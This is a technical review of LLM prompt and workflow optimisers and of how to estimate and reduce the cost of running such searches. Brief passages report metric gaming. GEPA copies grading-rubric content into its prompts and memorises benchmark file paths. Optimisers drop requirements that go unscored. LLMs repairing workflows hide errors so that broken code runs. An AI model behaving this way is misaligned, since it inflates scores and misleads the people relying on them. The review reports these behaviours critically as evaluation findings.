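
### From guessing to score histories

The simplest method is Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022. It gives an LLM a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it write an instruction that would produce them. It does this many times, scores every instruction and keeps the best. An optional stage refines the instructions over several rounds, but *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) notes that this stage stopped helping after a few rounds and is off by default.

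OPRO, from 2023, shows an LLM a list of earlier instructions with their scores and has it write a new one. The program then scores the new instruction and adds it to the list with its score. The LLM adviser for hyperparameter tuning works the same way, but it proposes numbers instead of text. If "Answer the question" scored 61 and "Answer with a name or date only" scored 68, the LLM has to guess why the second instruction scored higher.

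Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended OPRO to systems with several steps. Each step has its own history, and every instruction gets the score of the whole system, however much it contributed. This scoring is crude, but giving the LLM the full history of all the steps did not seem to work any better.

### Instructions and examples together in MIPROv2

DSPy is a library in which developers describe a program of LLM steps and leave the prompts to an optimiser. Its best-known optimiser, MIPROv2, builds on the MIPRO method of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, which also searches for worked examples to put in each prompt. It has three stages:

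1. It runs the program on training questions and keeps the records of runs that scored well. Each record holds every step's input and output, so it supplies examples even for steps that nobody has labelled.
2. An LLM writes several instructions for each step, after reading summaries of the data and the program along with some of the examples.
3. TPE looks for the best combination of one instruction and one set of examples per step. Each trial uses a small random batch of questions, and at intervals the combination with the best average gets a full evaluation.

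The third stage turns an open-ended problem back into an ordinary choice between categories. With two steps, ten instructions and ten example sets per step, there are 10,000 combinations, which TPE can handle. But the list is fixed by then, so if none of the ten instructions mentions a rule that the task needs, TPE can't add it.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama 3 8B, a small LLM. These are four of their seven tasks, with scores in per cent on test questions:

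| Task | Starting prompt | Instructions only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Examples accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four tasks. The exception was the task in the second row, where the required format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date, a place or something else, which a few examples can't cover. The optimisers could not infer all the formatting rules for that task, so the starting prompt had to state them.

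MIPRO needs a metric that reliably separates good runs from bad ones. It treats every step of a high-scoring run as sound, so a run that reached the right answer by luck can end up in the prompt as an example to follow.

### Learning from failures in GEPA

Like Agentic AutoRAG, GEPA learns from the reasons for failure as well as from the score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced it with this loop:

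1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on a small batch of training questions. Record what each step did, along with any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
3. Have an LLM read these records, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt of one step.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it does better, score it on a larger validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.

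When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 1, GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by treating each validation question as a separate objective. It keeps the prompts that have the best score on at least one question, drops any that another prompt dominates, and draws from the rest in proportion to how many questions each one leads. A prompt that leads on 12 questions is three times as likely to be drawn as one that leads on four. Always revising the best prompt so far can use up the search budget on one idea that has no room left to improve. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's selection method on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, where it gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

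One of their tasks, PUPA, shows what the revisions look like. A model receives a private query and has to ask a more powerful outside LLM for help without revealing anything about the user. For example, a student who wants help with an essay might mention her professor, her course code and her town. The starting prompt contains little more than this task description and scores 82.26.

The first revision scores 90.99. It lists what to generalise or leave out, including names, places, dates and web links, and requires a paragraph explaining how the request protects the user's privacy. The professor and the town should now disappear, but the prompt doesn't mention course codes.

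The second revision scores 94.44. It adds institutions and course codes to the list, with the example of writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" instead of "HHV". It also adds an instruction to summarise the user's text rather than pass it on, so the essay itself stays private. The next revision in the same line scores 94.67, so nearly all of the gain came from these two revisions.

GEPA works best when the evaluator returns an explanation with a low score. Agrawal and colleagues note that people can write these explanations for the training questions before the search starts, so no one has to write them while it runs.

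The table lists what each method used and gained. The gains were measured on different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Runs per task | Reported gain | What the metric must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and select, as in APE | 320 to 7,068 | 10.9 points, six tasks, GPT-4.1 mini | A score for each prompt |
| OPRO, adapted to several steps | 10,000 to 25,000 | 2.9 points, HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | A score for each prompt |
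| MIPRO | 10,000 to 25,000 | 10.3 points, HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | A score that identifies good runs |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 | 12.2 points, six tasks, GPT-4.1 mini | A score for each question, preferably with reasons |

The first row is Chen's version of the method. The OPRO and MIPRO figures assume 20 to 50 full trials on 500 training questions. MIPROv2 gained 5.6 points on GEPA's six tasks. GEPA uses most of its runs to score prompts on the validation set, and the best prompts needed feedback from only 79 to 737 training runs.

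### Tests of prompt optimisers in 2026

Chen compared GEPA with a simpler method, close to plain APE, to see how much of GEPA's gain comes from reflecting on failures and how much from trying many prompts. For HotpotQA, the simpler method involved writing 20 prompts and scoring each on the same 50 questions. Over GEPA's six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.14. GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs per task, at a cost of $11.34, while the simpler method used 1,761, at a cost of $7.70.

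The exact tie is partly a coincidence. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA and about 5 better on one set of maths problems, while the simple method was ahead on three other tasks. The simple method's win on HoVer came after Chen raised the budget from 620 runs to 7,068. With the original HoVer result, its average would have been 59.6. Chen also reports only one search per task. Even so, the simple method is worth trying before an elaborate optimiser.

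The simple method's prompts were also much shorter. On PUPA, they were 1,459 characters long and scored 94.09, while GEPA's were 6,074 characters long and scored 90.10. Long prompts can accumulate details that help only on the training questions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It included lessons on named benchmark tasks, with exact file paths and error messages.

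Other results from 2026 range from large gains to large losses:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimisers on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. Of the 72 searches, 49% ended below the zero-shot score, the score with no optimisation. On one task, though, all six optimisers helped, by up to 6.8 points.
- In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA gained 5.6 and 7.6 points on maths problems with two different models, and nothing on HotpotQA with either.
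- In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had only 30 training examples and its prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. A fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0%.
- *SecureForge* (2026) used optimisers to reduce vulnerabilities in generated code, and GEPA did significantly better than MIPRO.
- Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, applied GEPA to teams of LLM agents. The effect ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, and optimisation became harder as the teams grew.

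Differences in starting prompts probably explain part of this spread. Agrawal and colleagues gained 31 points on HotpotQA, but they started from a one-line prompt that only named the input and output fields. A team that has already written a careful prompt has much less to gain.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, offer another explanation, based on why the model fails. A prompt can correct a wrong format or a misunderstood instruction, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks or make room for an answer that exceeds the output limit. When they cut the limit to 150 tokens, every optimiser scored at the bottom of the scale. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a revision.

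Four kinds of optimiser also produced no significant gain on qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model. On financial analysis, the starting prompt scored 0.667, a handwritten one 0.669, and GEPA improved the score by only 0.002. This part of the evidence is weaker because most of these tests used 5 development questions, 8 validation questions and 20 held-out ones, so they could easily miss a moderate gain.

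With GPT-6, GEPA raised the financial score from 0.70 to 0.89. GEPA is efficient because it uses detailed feedback on failed answers, but it also reconstructed parts of the grading rubric from that feedback and included them in the new prompt. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to the rubric content and the rest to better instructions. (They give the total gain as 0.14, but their scores differ by 0.19.)

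A search can also weaken requirements that the metric doesn't measure. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) reports that optimisers moved prompts from a restricted output format towards open-ended reasoning. The harm became visible when the output budget was tight. Any requirement that must still hold after the search has to be part of the score.

### AdaSeek's three layers

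Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) warn in *FAPO* that a search over prompts alone can miss a bottleneck elsewhere in a chain of steps. For example, He and colleagues tested a workflow for sorting a list of words, which never got the order exactly right. Optimising its prompts with DSPy raised accuracy to 42%, while their own tool, Cognify, reached 99%, mainly by rewriting the workflow's code.

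Cognify's search algorithm, AdaSeek, divides the possible changes into three layers:

- structure, such as splitting a step in two or running several copies of it and combining their outputs;
- steps, such as which LLM a step calls or how its code works;
- prompts, such as adding worked examples or an instruction to reason first.

A fully layered search tries several structures, several step settings for each structure, and several prompts for each of those settings. This covers the space well, but a small budget leaves too few trials for each part of the search. AdaSeek begins with a flat search over everything and adds layers only if trials remain. It estimates that a layer with *n* choices to make needs *n*¹·¹ trials, and multiplies these estimates for nested layers.

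Suppose a workflow has two structural choices, three step choices and six prompt choices, and the budget is 64 trials. The flat round searches all 11 choices together and takes 11¹·¹, or about 14 trials. The second round searches structure in an outer layer and the other nine choices in an inner layer, which takes 2¹·¹ × 9¹·¹, or about 24 trials. The last 26 trials go to a search with all three layers, enough to try roughly two structures, two or three step settings for each structure, and five or six prompt settings for each step setting.

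TPE picks the options within each layer. AdaSeek also uses a form of successive halving to drop weak structures early, giving the stronger ones more trials of their inner settings instead of more training epochs.

On HotpotQA, He and colleagues compared 128 of these trials with a full grid of 4,096 configurations. Cognify missed one point on the grid's Pareto frontier and found five that the grid did not have. The grid covered every configuration in its space, so the extra points must come from options outside that space, such as examples that Cognify collected during the search, or from random variation in the scores.

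### Does classical AutoML carry over?

Classical AutoML methods can search settings that have no gradient, such as a decision tree's maximum depth. Auto-WEKA searched settings of this kind in 2012. He et al. list the lack of a gradient for a change of prompt or model among several reasons why classical AutoML methods do not work for these workflows, but it rules out only gradient training.

Another reason is size, since workflows have tens of steps while neural networks have billions of parameters. But AutoML mostly searches over hyperparameters, and Auto-WEKA had 786 of them. A smaller space should make the classical methods easier to use, and He and colleagues themselves say it makes Bayesian optimisation possible.

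Their point about unknown options is stronger. An LLM may propose new prompts or code during the search, so there is no complete list of candidates at the start. This rules out weight sharing, which greatly reduced the compute needed for neural architecture search but requires one large network containing all the candidates. TPE also needs a list, but MIPRO can provide one by writing the candidates before searching among them.

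The small budget is a good argument against reinforcement learning, which took 12,800 trials in Zoph and Le's architecture search. He et al. extend the argument to Bayesian optimisation, but their own results contradict this. They varied the budget on a task that turns questions into database queries. Flat search, which is ordinary TPE, did best at the smallest budget of 16 trials, where it was supposed to fail. The new layers helped at larger budgets, with two layers best at 64 trials and three at 128.

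Most of classical AutoML therefore carries over, including TPE and successive halving, both of which AdaSeek uses. But an LLM now writes many of the options, and new models come out so often that users have to repeat the search.

Assigning credit to individual steps is still difficult. AdaSeek scores only complete workflows. *Optimas* (Wu et al., 2026) instead learns a separate score for each component and keeps adjusting it so that a local improvement also improves the whole system. On five systems, this beat strong alternatives by an average of 11.92%.

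### BayesFlow and MoFlow

Cognify starts from a human-written workflow, while other systems have an LLM write one from scratch, usually as code. AFlow, a benchmark for newer systems, has an LLM revise a complete workflow, runs the result on validation questions, and uses tree search to choose which version to revise next.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, build workflows one step at a time. An LLM adds a step to each of several partial workflows, then finishes each one in a few different ways so that the program can run and score it. Partial workflows that lead to good scores are more likely to survive into the next round. A second process takes a good complete workflow and asks for one important edit. The aim is to draw workflows *s* with probability

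$$q(s) \propto p(s)\, e^{R(s)}$$

where *p*(*s*) is how likely the LLM is to write that workflow anyway and *R*(*s*) is its validation accuracy, from 0 to 1.

This formula favors more accurate workflows only mildly. A workflow with 80% accuracy gets 1.22 times the weight of one with 60%, and a perfect one gets 2.7 times the weight of one that always fails. But BayesFlow returns the workflow with the highest validation score from the entire search, rather than a random draw, so much of the selection happens at the end, as in APE.

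On six benchmarks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BayesFlow averaged 80.8% and AFlow 76.2%. Half of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where AFlow sometimes failed to produce a working workflow. BayesFlow's 9-point gain on hard maths problems is more convincing. BayesFlow also usually used fewer tokens, partly because it scores each workflow once, while AFlow scores each one five times. Yuan and colleagues also had to tell the LLM not to hide errors when repairing a workflow, because code that catches every error will run even if the fault is still there.

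BayesFlow maximises accuracy alone. Lu, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *MoFlow*, optimise workflows for five objectives: accuracy, cost, latency, consistency over repeated runs, and robustness to rewording of the question. Their tree search builds a workflow through small edits. Each point in the tree stores a set of achievable trade-offs instead of one score, and each trial uses a different random weighting of the objectives. Users can then choose any weighting and look up a suitable workflow without a new search. For software repairs, the workflows ranged from a single step that used 25,000 tokens to four steps that used 194,000.

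A partial workflow can't run, so MoFlow predicts its value with a surrogate model, a neural network trained on completed workflows. The online version trains this network during the search. The offline version uses a network trained on records of earlier searches and runs no workflows.

Lu and colleagues compared MoFlow with six other systems on six benchmarks, using 11 weightings and running the other systems separately for each one. MoFlow's average hypervolume was 10.9% higher than the best competitor's in the online version and 12.8% higher in the offline one. On AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, the online search used 132 million tokens to run workflows, while the other systems averaged between 6 and 29 million per weighting. A user who already knows the right weighting would therefore use fewer tokens by running one of the other systems once. The offline version used only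 about 3 million tokens, but it learned from records of online searches on the same six benchmarks, so a new task would probably use more.

MoFlow calculates consistency as 1 minus four times the variance in accuracy, so a workflow that gives a wrong answer every time gets a perfect consistency score. A user who puts all the weight on consistency could end up with such a workflow.

### When to read 20 failures instead

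GEPA's search on HotpotQA took 6,871 runs. Reading 20 wrong answers, along with what each step produced, takes perhaps an hour, and the failures often point to something other than the prompt:

| What the failures show | What to change |
|---|---|
| Right facts in the wrong format, length or tone | The prompt |
| A misunderstood rule | The prompt |
| The necessary passage never reached the LLM | Retrieval |
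| The LLM had the evidence and reasoned badly | The model, or the division into steps |
| The answer stops halfway | The output limit |
| The answer is right and the score is wrong | The metric |

The last row gives the best reason to read failures before searching. Yang and Li reviewed 12 failures by hand and revised their automatic judge three times as a result. A search scored by the original judge would have optimised for its mistakes.

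A random sample of 20 failures is enough to find the common problems. If a fault causes 20% of all failures, the sample has a 99% chance of including it. For a fault that causes 5% of failures, the chance is 64%, so rare problems need a larger sample or an automated search.

Some optimisers now also begin by studying what kinds of mistakes a model makes and why, as the agents in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) do. In one case, the main problem was that the answers were too long. The agent told the model to reply with the minimum phrase, which raised accuracy to 66.0%. A person would have noticed the problem after reading a few answers and fixed it with a one-sentence instruction.

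Reading failures and editing prompts works better when there are only one or two prompts, the failures have a few obvious causes, or there is no trustworthy automatic score. GEPA's result with 30 examples suggests it is also better when examples are scarce. Automated search makes more sense when a workflow has many prompts that affect each other, or when a team has to adapt the same system to several models. It also needs a reliable metric and enough held-out questions to check for overfitting.

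Running four or five quite different prompts several times each on the same questions can quickly show whether the wording matters at all. If scores differ no more between prompts than between repeated runs of one prompt, a search will mostly select prompts whose runs happened to score well. *p1* (2026) found this pattern on AIME maths problems, where randomness in the model's answers mattered much more than the prompt. The questions whose scores did depend on the prompt tended to gain most from optimising it.

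## Working out what a search will cost when inference is slow

Nearly all the money and time in a search over prompts or pipelines goes to running the system, so a few numbers are enough to estimate both in advance. The estimate hardly matters when one run takes ten seconds, but when a run takes an hour, whether to search at all often depends on it.

### Cost and elapsed time

The cost of a search is

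$$\text{cost} = T \times Q \times R \times (g + j) + I \times b$$

where *T* is the number of trials, *Q* the number of questions, *R* how often the system repeats each question, *g* the average cost of generating one output and *j* the cost of judging it. *I* is the number of different indexes the search needs and *b* the cost of building one. If people have to read the outputs, their pay goes into *j* and is usually the largest item.

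Elapsed time also depends on how much can run at once:

$$\text{time} = \frac{T}{B} \times \left\lceil \frac{B \times Q \times R}{P} \right\rceil \times h$$

Here *h* is how long one run takes, including scoring, and *P* is how many runs can go at once. *B* is the number of trials the optimiser proposes together, and the brackets mean rounding up. *B* is 1 for an optimiser that waits for each result before it picks the next configuration, and can be as large as *T* for random search. Building the indexes takes extra time.

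Rounding up to whole hours can lengthen a search. If each trial has 100 one-hour tasks and the machines can run 60 at a time, every trial takes two hours, and a third of the machines are idle during the second. Thirty trials take 60 hours. If the optimiser proposes three trials at a time, the same machines finish all thirty in 50 hours, but the optimiser chooses each trial using slightly older information.

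### Three searches of 30 trials

Take 30 trials on 100 items with no repeats, which makes 3,000 runs, and apply the formulas to three systems.

The first is a classifier for tabular data. Suppose it trains in ten seconds and labels 100 rows almost instantly. The search takes five minutes and costs about 13 cents on a machine that rents for $1.50 an hour. Training is a cost per trial, so it goes with the indexes in the formula.

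The second is a RAG system with an LLM judge. Suppose each prompt has 3,000 tokens, about enough for twelve small chunks and some instructions, and each answer has 500. OpenAI's price list in late November 2026, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so each answer costs 1.1 cents. The judge is the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40. It reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 per answer, which costs 1.6 cents. The 3,000 answers cost $33 to generate and $48 to judge. Judging them with GPT-6 Luna, at OpenAI's September price of $0.10 and $0.50, would cost 60 cents, though a small model may be a worse judge.

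Building the indexes is an additional cost. In a search space like Orbach and colleagues', which has 18 possible indexes, 30 random trials need about 15 of them. At an assumed $2 per index, that adds $30 and brings the total to $111.

If each run takes ten seconds and 20 can run at once, this search finishes in 25 minutes. Some pipelines are much slower. In *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design*, Orlova, Gubina and colleagues (2026) tried 648 configurations on chemistry questions, which took about 324 compute-hours per subject.

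Waiting longer can lower the price. OpenAI discounts requests by 30% if they may take up to two hours and by 40% if they may take up to eight. But the judge can't start until the answers are back, so with the two-hour option a trial may take four hours and 30 trials in sequence may take five days, which is a long wait to save $24. Random search can send all 3,000 questions together and get the same discount within four hours.

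The third system is an agent that works for an hour on each task. The search needs 3,000 task-hours, which is 125 days if the tasks run one after another. If all 100 tasks in a trial run at once and the 30 trials run in sequence, it takes 30 hours. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $3.26 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs where tests check the agent's fix. At that rate the search costs $9,780. The cheapest agent in that data cost 8 cents per task and the most expensive $32, so the same 3,000 tasks could cost from $240 to $96,000.

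| | Classifier | RAG with a judge | One-hour agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 13 cents | $111 | $9,780 |
| Time, one run after another | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 125 days |
| Time, items in parallel, trials in sequence | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 hours |

### Why covering the space is the wrong target

He and colleagues estimate that covering a space of 4¹² configurations would cost about $168,000. This figure can mislead because it assumes one 1,000-token GPT-4o output per configuration, with no repeats, no judge and free input tokens.

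With 100 questions per configuration, covering the space would cost $16.8 million. A budget of $100 would pay for only 100 configurations, or 0.0006% of the space instead of 0.06%.

The number of full trials a budget covers is more useful to know than the share of the space it covers. A set of 100 random configurations is almost certain to include one from the best 5%, however large the space is. If each of the workflow's three LLM steps writes 1,000 tokens, $100 pays for only 33 configurations, which still have an 82% chance of including one.

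### What agent evaluations have cost

The best public record of agent costs is the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on the same benchmarks and publishes the cost of each test. The team ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. Spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark, Online Mind2Web, because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

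Testing one agent on a whole benchmark is the equivalent of one trial. The last column of the table multiplies Ndzomga's medians by 30:

| Benchmark | Tasks | One trial, median | One trial, highest | 30 trials at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $660 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $1,680 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1,980 |
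| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $67 | $625 | $2,010 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $4,200 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $4,890 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $8,280 |

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the costs from the leaderboard's logs at uniform prices. Running 34 agents on 48 of the SWE-bench tasks cost $5,399.89, or $159 per agent, which is close to Ndzomga's median.

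Benchmarks of longer work cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates about $9,500 for one agent on PaperBench, where the agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Thirty trials would cost about $285,000. An attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model calls. Grading it with a small judge adds $66, but a stronger judge, OpenAI's o1, would add about $830, twice the cost of the attempt itself. Running each of the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise its bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

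Most of these figures come from 2025 models, and cheap models have improved a lot since then. In a post about DeepSeek V4 Flash from July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison describes a chart of cost per task on a broad set of tests. The model cost about 2.8 cents per task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3. At those rates, 3,000 tasks would cost about $84 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $1,200 to $9,000 with the models that beat it.

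List prices alone can't predict the cost per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Astra matched Fable's score at about 40% of the cost per task. The gap presumably comes mainly from how many tokens each model used.

Published costs also need checking. Srinivasan and Menzies found one result listed at $489.29 that should have been $41.76, apparently because the log included some tokens twice. Sixteen other results used prices for OpenAI's o3 model that were five times its later prices.

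### Reasoning effort and long tasks

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they act, and it can change *g* more than any other choice except the model itself. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran an agent with the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five bug-fixing tasks. The average run cost 11.7 cents at low effort and 56.1 cents at the maximum. At those averages, 3,000 runs would cost $351 or $1,683. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so more reasoning could improve the results only slightly.

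Harder tasks leave more room for improvement, but extra effort doesn't reliably help there either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Effort therefore belongs in the search space, because fixing it at the maximum may cost nearly five times as much per trial without improving accuracy.

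Long tasks are expensive because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps, the model has processed 2.55 million input tokens, which cost $5.10 at GPT-6.2 Sol's standard price. After 100 steps, it has processed 10.1 million, which cost $20.20. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input.

Prompt caching greatly reduces this cost, because the provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it. With Sol's cache prices, the same input costs about 50 cents for 50 steps and $1.49 for 100, so an estimate that ignores the cache can be wrong by a factor of ten. Caching also affects how the cost is split between input and output. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input tokens accounted for most of the cost of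 coding agents. In Smékal's runs, where 96.3% of the input came from the cache, output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the bill.

Costs also vary between identical runs. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 bugs, and the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

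This randomness adds little uncertainty to the total cost. Smékal found that the costs of repeated runs typically differ from their average by a factor of about 1.34. Over 3,000 runs, these differences largely cancel out, so the total is uncertain by less than 1%. Randomness affects elapsed time more, because a trial isn't finished until its slowest task is. If running times vary as much as costs do, the slowest of 100 one-hour tasks takes about two hours, and the 30-hour search takes more than 60. The real delay is likely to be longer, since tasks also differ from each other.

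Systematic errors in *g* are the bigger risk to the budget. On SWE-bench, Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium ones. An estimate of the full cost from medium tasks alone was 20% too low, while one from a random sample of tasks was within 2%. Costs vary even more between configurations than between tasks. *FlowMaker* (Liakopoulos, Sinha and Yadwadkar, 2026) examined 24,310 combinations of workflows, models and hardware settings for summarising and translating a document. The slowest took 189 times as long as the fastest, and the most expensive cost 8,725 times as much as the cheapest.

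The best protection against a bad cost estimate is a small pilot with randomly chosen tasks and at least one cheap and one expensive configuration. The estimate should use the mean cost, because the median barely reflects the few very expensive runs. Even one run improves the prediction. Smékal used the pattern from four earlier tasks to predict the cost of a new task under 32 other combinations of effort and task description. Without any run on the new task, the typical error was 161%. One 11-cent run reduced it to 36%, and ten runs to 25%. After one run, the budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the true cost in 90% of cases. Asking the model for an estimate is a poor substitute for a pilot, since all the models Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own usage.

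### Waits that money cannot shorten

More machines shorten the search in the agent example, but they can't shorten every wait. MLE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions, allows 24 hours per attempt. All 75 competitions can run at once, but if the agents use the full time, each trial still takes a day, and 30 trials in sequence take 30 days on any number of machines.

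Delayed outcomes slow a search even more than slow inference does. Suppose a company wants its support chatbot to help retain customers, and measures this by the share who are still customers 90 days after a conversation. Each trial then takes 90 days, even though the chatbot answers in seconds and the answers cost almost nothing. Thirty trials run one after another take more than seven years.

AutoML can often score models on slow outcomes without waiting for them. It may take years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, but the search can score every new classifier against records of old loans, because the classifier's predictions have no effect on what those borrowers did. A chatbot's reply, however, helps determine whether a customer stays or leaves, so old records don't show how a customer would have reacted to a new reply from a new configuration.

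Running all 30 configurations at once cuts the wait to 90 days, but with 30,000 customers, each configuration gets only 1,000. If 80% of customers stay on average, chance alone moves a group's result by about 1.3 points in either direction. The luckiest of 30 equally good configurations will look about 2.6 points better than average, so a real improvement of one point would be very hard to detect. Testing two configurations on 15,000 customers each gives a much clearer answer, but compares too few configurations to be much of a search.

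The models may also change during the wait. Artificial Analysis reported on GPT-6 Astra as a new model on 9 September 2026, and OpenAI's price list included its successor before the end of November, less than 90 days later. A company that has to wait this long for an outcome can use it to compare a few finalists, but needs a faster score for the search.

### The break-even test

A search is worth its cost if

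$$\text{expected gain per query} \times \text{queries served} > \text{cost of the search}$$

The gain is the improvement over the configuration the user would otherwise have chosen, such as a sensible default. It has to be measured in money, and it should allow for the chance that the search finds nothing better. The cost should include the labor of setting up the search, which for a small RAG system can easily exceed the $111 for running it.

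Savings are the easiest gains to calculate. The syftr searches found pipelines that were, on average, 37% cheaper than a default at the same accuracy. That saves 0.4 cents on an answer that costs 1.1 cents, so a $111 search pays for itself after about 27,000 questions, or four weeks at a help desk that gets 1,000 questions a day. Better answers can be worth much more. If the search prevents two wrong answers in every hundred, and each would cost $5 of a support worker's time, it saves ten cents per question and pays for itself in little more than a day.

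A large percentage saving can still be a small amount of money. Liakopoulos and colleagues found that fixed choices cost 2.93 times as much to serve, on average, as choices that their system adapted to the load. But the most expensive option in their document example cost only 0.17 cents per request. At a saving of two thirds, it would take about 100,000 requests to recover $111.

Suppose a search costing $9,780 lets the one-hour agent fix three more bugs per hundred, and each fix is worth $50. The gain is $1.50 per task, so the search breaks even after 6,520 tasks. A company that sells the agent and runs 10,000 tasks a day should do the search because it would break even in less than a day, while a team with 20 bugs a week would need more than six years.

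New models will lead that team to search again long before six years have passed, so only the tasks it runs before the next search count. If that search is six months away, the team will run 520 tasks and gain $780. One trial on 100 tasks costs $326, so the team can afford two.

The cheaper option can also be the worse choice when a correct result is valuable. Srinivasan and Menzies cite an agent that cost $34.16 to run on 48 bugs, while the most accurate agent cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 percentage points higher. The cheaper agent saves $2.85 per bug. If the difference in accuracy is real, the expensive agent is the better buy whenever a fix is worth more than about $19.50, which pays for very little of a programmer's time. But with only 48 bugs, the difference could be due to chance, and a team might pay five times as much for no improvement.

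The same test can decide when to stop. In Strand and colleagues' search on HotpotQA, the last 20 of the 30 trials added less than a point of accuracy, which is within the variation between searches. Those trials would be worth running for a service with millions of queries, where even a fraction of a point matters, but a small team would do better to stop after ten.

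## Making each trial cheaper

Six measures can reduce the work in each trial. They are listed in the order worth trying, from reusing earlier work, which leaves every score unchanged, to predicting scores without running the pipeline, since those predictions can be badly wrong.

### Reuse indexes and saved outputs

A search should never build the same index twice. In the $111 search priced earlier, building a new index for every trial would have doubled the cost of indexing from $30 to $60. Strand and colleagues' program loads a saved index if it has one and otherwise builds one.

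Retrieval results can be reused too. The ten chunks closest to a question include the closest three and the closest five, so in Orbach and colleagues' search space, 18 rounds of retrieval, one per index, are enough for all 162 configurations. This saves little when retrieval is only a database lookup, but a lot when an LLM rewrites the question first.

Saved answers can be reused when the metric changes. A team that finds its judge too lenient can regrade them without generating new ones. *RAG-Stack* applies the same idea to hardware changes. New graphics processors change a pipeline's speed but should hardly change its answers, so RAG-Stack keeps the old quality scores, predicts the new speeds and needs only a few extra trials.

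The main risk of caching is reusing a result that is out of date. To prevent this, the cache key has to include everything that affects the result, including the documents, the prompt and the exact version of the model. A cache also returns the same answer every time, so a search that repeats questions to average out random variation has to bypass it. If latency is an objective, cached answers will make a slow pipeline look fast.

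### Run free checks before paying a judge

A short program can catch answers that any judge should fail, such as empty replies, error messages and text that breaks off at the output limit. It can also pass any answer identical to the reference, so the judge only has to score the rest.

The saving depends on the kind of answer. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) compared ways of choosing which retrieved text goes into the prompt, and the best one produced exact matches on 36% of HotpotQA questions. At that rate, the $48 judging bill in the earlier example would fall to about $31. Long answers almost never match exactly, so for them the program saves money only on the failures.

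These checks are low-risk because they decide only the obvious cases. Using a word-overlap score to weed out weak configurations before judging is much riskier. These are the average scores of Orbach and colleagues' three generators on questions about AI papers:

| Generator | Token recall | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.53 |

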